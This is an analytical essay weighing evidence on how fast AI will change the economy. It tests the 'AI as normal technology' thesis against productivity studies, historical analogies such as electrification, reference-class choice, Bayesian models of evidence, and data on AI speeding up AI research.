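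Experiments show more reliably what people do with an AI tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports on a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in real workplaces. Workers with access to it spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved over 3.5 hours. If these regular users accounted for the whole effect, they made up just over a third of the workers with access. Suggestive evidence also indicates that regular users finished documents 5 to 25% faster.

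A person can change how much time they spend on email without coordinating with anyone else. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a similar limit in a Gallup survey, where frequent AI users reported spending less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborated. People are doing some of their own tasks faster within much the same working arrangements, as when the first electrified factories kept their shafts and belts.

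### More code, fewer extra releases

AI should raise output first in software, since programmers adopted it early and can test its work quickly. In a 2026 study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The gap is close to what a bottleneck would produce. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up a third of the job. If AI makes them 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by 27%. The close match is partly luck, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding and 180% was the largest effect the researchers found. But a much larger rise in releases would have been a serious problem for Narayanan's account, and the researchers did not find one.

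*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the developers were not simply submitting more bad code.

This is good evidence for faster adoption within a firm. Managers set an ambitious target and their staff met it without waiting for a generation of older programmers to retire. It is weaker evidence about output, because developers who have to double their pull requests can propose smaller or less important changes. Even if every change was as useful as before, doubling the code at one company need not double the amount of software that customers want.

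### National productivity

In November 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They concluded that consumers and firms were adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged the effects on employment and productivity to be small so far, with some signs of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They completed most of the analysis in June.

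Over the three years to mid-2026, the American economy grew by about 2.5% a year while employment growth slowed almost to zero, so productivity rose. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing supports their view, since productivity growth picked up when few people were using AI for many hours.

AI's clearest effect on the economy has come from building it rather than using it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3% of American national output, according to TechInformed. Demand for memory chips and other equipment has pushed up prices enough to raise overall inflation. Capital investment counts towards output as soon as it happens, whether or not the data centres ever raise productivity. Railways and electric power also required huge investments before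 most of their benefits arrived, but other projects attracted huge investments and never paid off.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives who used AI did so for about an hour and a half a week on average, and about 90% said it had made little difference to their firm. The normal-technology view predicts answers like these for the first few years. They also fit the early part of a productivity J-curve, or a technology that will never do much for most firms.

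People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly can accept the same figures. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still to come. The scenario in *AI 2027* also doesn't require ordinary firms to become much more productive before AI research speeds up. Although a national productivity surge by 2026 would have been strong evidence against the historical pattern, the lack of one is only weak evidence for it, because hardly anyone's forecast required a surge so soon.

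## Whether AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies

The slow spread of electric motors and office computers is evidence about AI only if the constraints that slowed them will also slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor need this assumption to forecast AI's adoption from that history, and their critics mostly dispute the assumption rather than the historical dates.

### When an analogy is a good argument

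In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each case. An argument by analogy needs both, because the shared features must be the ones that caused the outcome. Suppose a drug damages rats' livers because one of their enzymes turns it into a poison. If people lack that enzyme, the experiment gives little reason to expect the same damage in them, even though rats and people are alike in many other ways.

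Paul Bartha, another philosopher, developed a similar standard in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Anyone who argues from analogy should explain how the known case produced its outcome, then look for differences that would break this connection in the new case. One such difference can defeat the argument, however much else the cases have in common.

The historical argument that AI is a normal technology has two premises. The first is that factories and offices took decades to benefit from electricity and computers because they had to acquire equipment, learn to use it and reorganise their work. The second is that organisations adopting AI face constraints of about the same severity, and that AI has no new property that loosens them.

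The historical premise is partly true, but many factory owners were waiting for cheap power and many farmers for better machines. The other premise, about AI, does not follow from calling AI a general-purpose technology, because a technology could meet every part of that definition within ten years.

### The causes of delay, one at a time

Most users of AI already have a phone or a computer, so the need for new infrastructure delays them much less than it delayed factory owners. It may still delay suppliers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip production and the expansion of power grids among the things that could hold AI back.

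AI is easier to start learning than earlier general-purpose technologies, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language. Learning what to trust it with takes longer, and users have to relearn this when the model changes. Narayanan, who evaluates AI agents for a living, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI.

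AI most resembles earlier general-purpose technologies in requiring organisations to reorganise work. An insurer that lets AI assess claims still has to decide who checks the results and who answers for mistakes. Some organisations reorganise quickly, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This change took months, but few organisations are as willing or able to use AI as OpenAI.

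In some fields, liability and regulation may make AI adoption slower than that of earlier technologies. They caused little delay in the standard historical cases, since factory owners needed little official permission to attach a motor to a loom and accountants needed none to use a spreadsheet. Narayanan says that regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's AI, in many cases for good reasons. A forecast of AI adoption in medicine based on factory electrification could therefore overestimate its speed.

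AI is also improving unusually quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is eightfold growth a year instead of a little over threefold. Triplett's figures show the price of computing power falling by about 15% a year, though the two measures are not directly comparable, since a task that takes eight times as long need not be worth eight times as much. Still, a technology that improves this fast should become good enough to use sooner.

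The biggest difference is that AI can do some of the work of adaptation. When factories adopted motors, people had to redraw the floor plans and retrain the machinists, and they did so at human speed. AI can write the code that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. This difference matters by Bartha's standard because it affects adaptation, which is the slow step. Computers had a weak version of the same ability, since programmers used them to write and test software, and offices still took years to benefit. But computers could not take over much of the planning, writing and explaining that reorganisation requires.

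### Whether AI can install itself

The AI Futures Project argues that people can easily fit AI into their work because it is general and in some ways similar to a person. A lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal, and a politician as they would a staffer. The comparison is stronger because organisations are already built around people, with managers, passwords, job descriptions and procedures for checking a junior employee's work. An AI system that can read the same documents and follow the same instructions might need no more rearrangement than a new employee does.

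This would also make a simple substitution far more valuable than it was in the 1890s. Factories that replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept their shafts saved less than 1% of their costs, because they spent so little on fuel. Many offices spend most of their budget on staff, so if AI could do a job as it stands, the employer could save a lot without redesigning anything, which has no good precedent in the history of electrification.

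Current systems are not yet colleagues of that kind. In a short study that the AI evaluation organisation METR published in its *Notes* in March 2026, AI agents wrote code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, but the people who maintained the software would have rejected roughly half of them. At OpenAI, in the six months to the summer of 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A manager who has to step in that often can't treat the agent as an independent worker. Both figures describe work that AI agents could barely attempt two years earlier, so they are weak evidence about how agents will perform at the end of the decade.

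A more durable reply is that much of adaptation is bargaining. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, that technologies spread slowly because people struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. AI can draft a hospital's new rota in seconds, but the nurses still have to accept it. It can prepare an application to a regulator, but the regulator still has to decide. AI should therefore shorten adaptation most where the work is programming and paperwork, and least where people's interests conflict. Historians have not measured how much of the delay in adopting earlier technologies came from each.

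### AI as a substitute for thinking

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises a separate objection that every earlier technology complemented cognition, whereas AI emulates it. theahura (2026) applies this to work in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that if AI does every job better than people, and whoever does a job better ends up with it, then new jobs will not keep people employed, because AI will take those too.

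Some earlier technologies also replaced mental work. Electronic computers replaced clerks who did arithmetic, and dial switches replaced telephone operators who had to understand what a caller wanted. But each of these machines replaced only one narrow kind of mental work, and the workers it displaced could move to other kinds. If AI replaces those other kinds too, past labour markets are a poor guide to what will happen.

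Narayanan replies with cases in which AI took over a task without eliminating the occupation. AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, he says, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because potential demand for translation is almost unlimited. He expects knowledge workers to become something like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting. These examples are good evidence that automating a task need not destroy jobs quickly, but weaker evidence about AI that can also check the translation, deal with the client and decide what is worth translating.

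Chess suggests that the crane operator's job might not last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a human and a computer as better than any computer alone. By about 2013, the human added nothing to the team. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess and attribute it to the computers' speed, but they argue that people already perform close to the limit in many other tasks. The chess analogy can be tested in the same way as the electricity analogy. Computers surpassed people at chess partly because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which a contract negotiation lacks.

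The argument that AI substitutes for thinking is mainly about where AI leads, and much less about when. Theahura assumes that AI will "end up" doing the jobs it does best, which could take five years or eighty. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It adds that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. Someone can therefore reject the word "normal" and still accept a forecast of gradual change.

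### AI research as an exception

Recursive self-improvement challenges the forecast more directly. Unlike motors, which did not design better motors, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected a self-improving loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor list.

AI already does a large share of the work in leading AI laboratories. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. That quarter, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents more than double what individual researchers can do. By mid-August, agents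 in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

Some of this work goes beyond writing code. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and in April 2026 a Claude model made it about 52 times as fast. In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week.

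People chose the goal and the scoring method in both tests, and the result on supervision did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. The tests are good demonstrations that AI can carry out research towards a fixed goal, but they don't show whether it can choose the goals.

A faster pace of progress overall would be better evidence of a loop. METR investigated this at Anthropic over eleven weeks by reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges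 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had the same one-time acceleration OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that acceleration.

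Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support, finding that capabilities in general accelerated around when reasoning models appeared. But one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic is moving faster than before but will not necessarily keep accelerating.

In November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is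 about seven times as fast.

The data don't show what caused the sudden change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Applying such a backlog would produce a jump that OpenAI could not repeat every year. The measure is also narrow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it leaves out the reinforcement-learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broad indices of capability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

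Faster progress is also not enough to make a feedback loop accelerate on its own. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. To use invented numbers, suppose a 10% better model supplies 20% more labour, which raises total effort by 10%, which makes the next model 12% better. Each improvement is then larger than the last. If a shortage of computing for experiments halves the effect of labour on total effort, the next model is only 6% better and the one after that 3.6%. The improvements keep shrinking and add up to about 25%.

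Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first link. Progress at Anthropic doubled even though the computing used for training grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. A milder view is still plausible, in which computing eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. Davidson says the evidence could still go either way.

### Narayanan's condition

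In July 2026, Narayanan qualified the normal-technology framework, saying that it holds unless a discontinuity arrives. This concedes less than it may seem to, because he separates four achievements that people often treat as one and argues that none implies any of the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement itself covers a wide range. At the low end, a system proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the high end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He expects progress soon on qualities that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and much slower progress on creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

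Anthropic responds to the point about creativity by saying that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make most progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without having brilliant ideas. Anthropic also took 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected for researchers' mistakes, the scores don't show that AI has better judgment than researchers, but the trend suggests that its judgment is improving.

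Narayanan bases his case about the economy on limits outside the laboratory, not on creativity. These limits include medical trials that last 10 to 15 years, regulation and the unwritten knowledge of professions. He thinks no laboratory milestone would remove them, and expects people to overcome them gradually over a couple of decades.

The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent AI could help overcome such bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. These limits can also loosen without superintelligence. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took a covid vaccine from design to authorisation in less than a year, because governments paid in advance, regulators reviewed data as it arrived and the disease was so common that the trial produced results quickly. A treatment meant to prevent dementia would still take years to test. But some outside limits depend on how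 much people want the product, and an AI system that kept producing promising drugs would give people a reason to want faster trials.

AI researchers' forecasts support Narayanan less than they seem to. In the survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report takes the later date to include the time needed for economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap therefore mostly shows how much answers depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

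Narayanan's condition also needs a clearer test. The AI Futures Project says its own forecast contains no discontinuity, because very fast growth is still continuous. The two sides could watch AI research speed up twofold, then fivefold, and still disagree about whether the condition had been met. A more useful test would look at the slow stages. If firms with the best AI began to complete in two years the kind of reorganisation that used to take ten, that would be strong evidence against the framework, even without a sudden jump in AI research.

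### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate. The choice of class matters because any case belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes will live to 80 will get one answer from records of smokers and another from records of runners, even if both sets of records are accurate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

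Electricity is only one possible comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, are better ones. Henry Farrell, with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares large language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense more information than any person could handle into a usable form. A price, for example, lets a baker respond to a bad harvest without knowing anything about it. Farrell's other comparison is with the industrial revolution. He borrows Shalizi's suggestion that it was itself a singularity, a transformation that made the future impossible to extrapolate, and adds that it is still going on.

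The AI Futures Project compares AI to paralegals and staffers, which suggests that AI would resemble additional workers. Economies can absorb those fairly quickly. In 1980, an exodus from Cuba increased Miami's labour force by about 7% within a few months, and the economist David Card found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of the city's other workers. His finding on low-skilled wages is disputed, but nobody thinks Miami took forty years to employ the newcomers.

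The forecasts in this table are rough extrapolations that start the clock at ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | Productivity surged about 36 years after the first factory motor, but gains came within a decade or two where power was cheap | A surge in the late 2050s, or in the 2030s if AI already counts as cheap |
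| The internet | Most Americans used it within about a decade, and productivity growth rose for about ten years and then fell back | Very wide use by the early 2030s and a temporary rise in growth |
| Markets and bureaucracies | They changed how societies make decisions over centuries | Deep social change with no useful date |
| Added workers | Employers put new arrivals to work within months or a few years | Higher output soon after AI can do whole jobs |
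| The industrial revolution | In Comin and Mestieri's model, Western growth began to rise about 65 years after invention sped up, and took 135 years to reach ten times its old rate | Little change before the 2080s, then growth far beyond anything on record |

The classes imply different sizes of effect as well as different dates. An economy growing at 0.2% a year takes about 350 years to double, and at 2% it takes 35. Another tenfold increase in the growth rate would bring the doubling time below four years. The industrial revolution is therefore an odd source of reassurance, since it had the slowest start in the table but the most extreme result.

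The gain in output from adding workers is also simple to estimate. In a standard model where labour earns 60% of income, doubling the workforce while keeping the same buildings and machines multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. This gain doesn't require anyone to reorganise, but it does require AI that can do whole jobs, enough chips to run it, and customers and courts willing to deal with it as they would with an employee.

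If Farrell is right that mechanisation, electricity, computers and AI are successive stages of one industrial revolution that is still under way, then electricity and computing cannot be treated as separate trials and averaged. This leaves everyone with less evidence, including people who expect AI to follow the earlier stages.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that reasoning from past cases, taken to its limit, could never predict a change larger than any before it. The essay cites the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a man takes the largest river he has seen for the largest there is. The warning is fair, but it shows only that a larger change is possible. Expecting the next technology to bring a larger change than all the earlier ones still requires a specific reason.

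### Whether history can choose the class

A common rule for choosing a reference class is to use the narrowest one with reliable data. This rule is hard to apply to AI because there have been only a few general-purpose technologies, and AI is the only technology that can write its own instructions for use. Wider classes have plenty of data but include inventions very different from AI, such as fertiliser.

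Comparing past technologies with each other requires no knowledge of AI, and it can narrow the choice of which ones to compare with AI by showing which features affected how fast they spread. The histories of factory power, hybrid corn and AT&T's switchboards suggest that technologies spread quickly when they are cheap, profitable and fit existing routines, and slowly when they are connected to everything an organisation does.

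To use those findings, however, a forecaster has to know which kind of technology AI is. That means testing AI systems and watching people use them to find out whether AI can work unsupervised, whether it fits into an existing job and whether it can do part of the reorganisation itself. A forecaster can learn from history which questions to ask and how much the answers would have mattered in 1910 or 1985.

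By late 2026, forecasters know enough about AI to start from something more specific than the average for major technologies. Those who compare it to electricity already believe that organisations will remain the bottleneck, and those who compare it to added workers already believe that AI will soon be competent and reliable enough to employ. Each side should be able to defend its belief without relying on the comparison. These beliefs could be tested by comparing similar firms making the same change, such as moving to a new records system, with and without AI agents. A large difference in completion times would count against using electricity's timetable, while a small one would show that the old constraints still hold.

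## Whether the historical evidence is independent of machine-learning evidence

Historical studies of technology adoption do not rely on machine-learning evidence. Devine read engineers' reports from around 1900 to learn how long American factories took to electrify, Griliches used records of corn planting, and Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's company documents. A flawed AI benchmark could not have affected their findings. The historical record is therefore attractive in a debate where much of the other evidence comes from tests of AI systems, often run by the companies that sell them.

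Different researchers produced the historical evidence, using different data and methods, so its source is independent of machine-learning evidence. But its relevance is not, because it bears on AI only if the constraints that slowed earlier general-purpose technologies will also apply to AI. Whether they will depends partly on what AI systems can do, which only evidence about AI can show.

Suppose ten people measure the temperature of a kitchen with ten different thermometers and all get 20°C. Their agreement is excellent evidence of the kitchen's temperature. It is evidence of the attic's temperature only if the two rooms are about equally warm, and more measurements of the kitchen can't show whether they are.

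The philosophers of science Bovens and Hartmann model this problem mathematically in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). They consider a scientist who tests a hypothesis with an instrument that may not work. In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable. One positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62.5%. If the scientist had known that the instrument worked, the same reading would have raised it to 75%. For a forecast about AI, the history of electrification is like the reading, and AI's resemblance to electrification is like the instrument working. Better dates for electrification improve the reading, but they can't show that AI resembles electrification.

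### How much history can move a forecast

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Let S be the statement that AI will transform the economy slowly, and R the statement that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies in the relevant way. Then

P(S) = P(S|R)·P(R) + P(S|not R)·P(not R).

Here P(S|R) is the probability of a slow transformation if AI resembles them. Suppose a forecaster thinks R is 70% likely, and that if R is false there is still a 20% chance of a slow transformation. The forecaster puts P(S|R) at 0.6 before reading any history and raises it to 0.9 after reading about factories and offices.

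| Probability of resemblance, P(R) | P(S) before the history | P(S) after the history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

If the forecaster concludes from tests of AI systems that resemblance is only 30% likely, the same history adds less than half as much. The gain equals P(R) multiplied by 0.3, the rise in P(S|R), so it is zero if the forecaster is certain there is no resemblance.

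Strong historical evidence makes the forecast depend more on evidence about AI. When P(R) falls from 0.7 to 0.3, a forecaster who has read the history lowers P(S) by 0.28, compared with 0.16 for one who hasn't. People who rely heavily on the history of electrification therefore have more reason than others to follow what AI systems can do.

The figure of 0.9 is generous if "slow" means forty years. Much of the delay in earlier cases came from waiting for better machines or cheaper power, so AI adoption might take less time even under the same constraints. The figure is more reasonable if "slow" means longer than a decade.

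The forecast also depends on the 20% chance of a slow transformation without resemblance. AI progress could stall, a war could cut off the supply of chips, or governments could regulate AI far more strictly than they regulated electric looms. Someone who thought these possibilities made a slow transformation 60% likely even without resemblance would get P(S) = 0.69 with P(R) at only 0.3. That forecaster would agree with the believer in electrification about the pace, but for mostly different reasons.

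Assuming that AI either resembles past technologies or doesn't is also a simplification. It may resemble them in hospitals but not in software companies, in which case a separate estimate for each industry would be more useful than one for the whole economy.

### What adoption data can add

Scientists can sometimes check a doubtful instrument against things they already know. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a new technique for dating archaeological finds. If it correctly dates objects that a reliable stonemason has inscribed with their dates, archaeologists can trust it more on objects without dates. Forecasters can similarly check the historical pattern of technology adoption by comparing what it implied for AI's first years on the market with what happened.

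So far this check has been weak, because people on both sides expected much the same thing. In November 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. They broadly agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Suppose that modest economic effects by 2026 had a 90% chance if R is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Observing them would raise P(R) only from 0.70 to 0.72.

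A finding about how quickly firms reorganise could change P(R) much more. If firms with the best AI turned out to reorganise in two years instead of ten, and that finding had a 5% chance under resemblance and a 40% chance without it, P(R) would fall from 0.70 to 0.23, and P(S) from 0.69 to 0.36. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say the famous chart of ChatGPT's early growth would be useful if it showed that the usual barriers to diffusion had weakened or disappeared. The chart doesn't show that, and neither do most counts of users. If firms reorganise slowly with today's AI, that is good evidence about today's AI but weaker evidence about systems that could do more of the reorganising themselves.

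### Breakthroughs and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, but they concede in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make their view more likely to be wrong. These claims conflict, at least when a breakthrough brings self-improvement closer.

Suppose the thesis has a 50% chance of being wrong if recursive self-improvement happens and a 20% chance otherwise. A reader who thinks recursive self-improvement is 20% likely should then think the thesis is 26% likely to be wrong. If a breakthrough raises the reader's estimate of self-improvement to 60%, the chance that the thesis is wrong rises to 38%. Whatever the exact numbers, if self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong, a breakthrough that makes self-improvement more likely also counts against the thesis, unless it supports the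 thesis in some other way.

Some informed people do put the probability that high. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that people might soon be able to build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. His 60% estimate is a personal judgment, and he helps run a company that is trying to build such systems. But he sees more of the relevant evidence than most outsiders.

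Narayanan and Kapoor can partly defend their statement. Most breakthroughs are poor evidence about self-improvement. And if outside obstacles would slow AI's effects even if AI could improve itself, self-improvement might raise the chance that they are wrong only from 20% to 25%. Going from 20% to 60% confidence in self-improvement would then raise the overall chance that they are wrong from 21% to 23%, which hardly anyone would notice. Their footnote doesn't indicate how much they think self-improvement would raise that chance, although the guide says that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

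The statement is therefore reasonable for a better chatbot and unreasonable for evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Narayanan seems to accept something like this. In a 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he named several results that would count against his view, and all of them concern AI systems rather than economic history. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss these three:

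- AI that learns from games or simulations and then does well on open-ended tasks in the real world. Narayanan said this would count strongly against the idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI development.
- An agent that a small team makes reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He would find this very convincing, since he doesn't expect cost to remain an obstacle for long.
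- AI companies that quickly let their own systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

By late 2026, AI companies had gone some way towards the last of these. A chart from OpenAI, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That is very fast adoption by historical standards. But spending measures how much researchers use agents, not how far they trust them. OpenAI's staff still intervened in more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed, and writing code is very different from running a team or approving purchases.

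Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their agent evaluations, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system to detect when AI reaches the capability needed for large effects in a given field. They write in the guide that reaching these thresholds will test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. This is a better position than the one about breakthroughs because the historical argument could fail the test. It would pass if AI became capable enough to transform a field and the field still changed slowly.

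### One historical argument or several

Someone defending the normal-technology view can cite electricity, computing and adoption lags across more than a hundred countries, but these three lines of evidence overlap. David studied electricity to explain computers, so their similarity is partly a result of his choice. The cross-country databases include electricity and personal computers, so citing all three counts both technologies twice. The cross-country studies also use much of the same data.

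Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, examine the common belief that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence. They say evidence can vary in what it tests, when each study checks a different consequence of the hypothesis, or in reliability, when a problem that would make one study misleading would not affect the others. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, discuss sponsorship bias, which makes a medical trial more likely to report that a drug is safe and effective. Two trials with the same sponsor may vary in what they test, by measuring different symptoms, and still share this bias.

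The historical studies cover subjects as different as the output of cotton mills and the replacement of telephone operators, and their weaknesses as evidence about the past are largely separate. An error in North Carolina's mill records, for example, would not affect AT&T's archives. But the studies share their greatest weakness as evidence about AI, which is that AI may not face the same constraints as earlier technologies.

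A simplified version of Claveau and Grenier's model, again with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose AI's transformation is 50% likely to be slow, and each past technology is 70% likely to be a fair guide to AI. A fair guide has a 90% chance of having spread slowly if AI's transformation will be slow, and a 30% chance if it will be fast. A technology that is not a fair guide, perhaps because historians chose it for its famous delay, spread slowly however fast AI's transformation will be. The table gives the probability that AI's transformation will be slow after a researcher has examined one, three or ten technologies and found that all of them spread slowly.

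| Technologies examined | If all are fair guides or none is | If each may be a fair guide or not, separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 86% |
| 10 | 64% | over 99% |

When the same doubt applies to all the technologies, two more cases add only seven percentage points of support. Ten cases, all slow, give no more support than one, because they suggest that somebody picked them for being slow. A fair sample of ten would include at least one fast technology about two thirds of the time.

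Claveau and Grenier found the same effect in their calculations. In one example, a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 79%, and a second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%. In about 28% of the combinations of assumptions they considered, testing slightly more varied consequences did not strengthen the case. They conclude that "more varied evidence gives more support" is a rule of thumb with many exceptions. Still, in their model, two sources with entirely separate weaknesses always give more support than two whose weaknesses are entirely shared.

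The historical record includes some fast adoptions, such as Iowa's quick switch to hybrid corn. These exceptions make the record more credible because they suggest that economic historians have not simply collected technologies that spread slowly. They also pull the forecast towards shorter delays.

The number of lines of evidence depends on the claim, and claims of shorter delays are better supported. At most three cases (steam, electricity and computing) support the claim that leading economies took decades to reorganise around a general-purpose technology, and the evidence on the last two comes mainly from one country. The evidence is more nearly independent for the weaker claim that organisations need several years to adapt even after a good product is on sale. It comes from a study of telephone exchanges and a study of firms with computers, which were done by different researchers using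 different records, and neither relied on David's analogy.

### From slow economic change to low risk

Even if AI were certain to take forty years to transform the economy, it could still cause a catastrophe in the fifth year. Thompson thinks the economic case for the normal-technology view fits much of the evidence so far, since growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists. He is much more worried about AI's risks, partly because AI can gain abilities its developers did not anticipate.

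Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their forecast about jobs, they explain, depends on the speed of diffusion, whereas their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The forty years that factories took to electrify are therefore no reason to worry less about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that they are.

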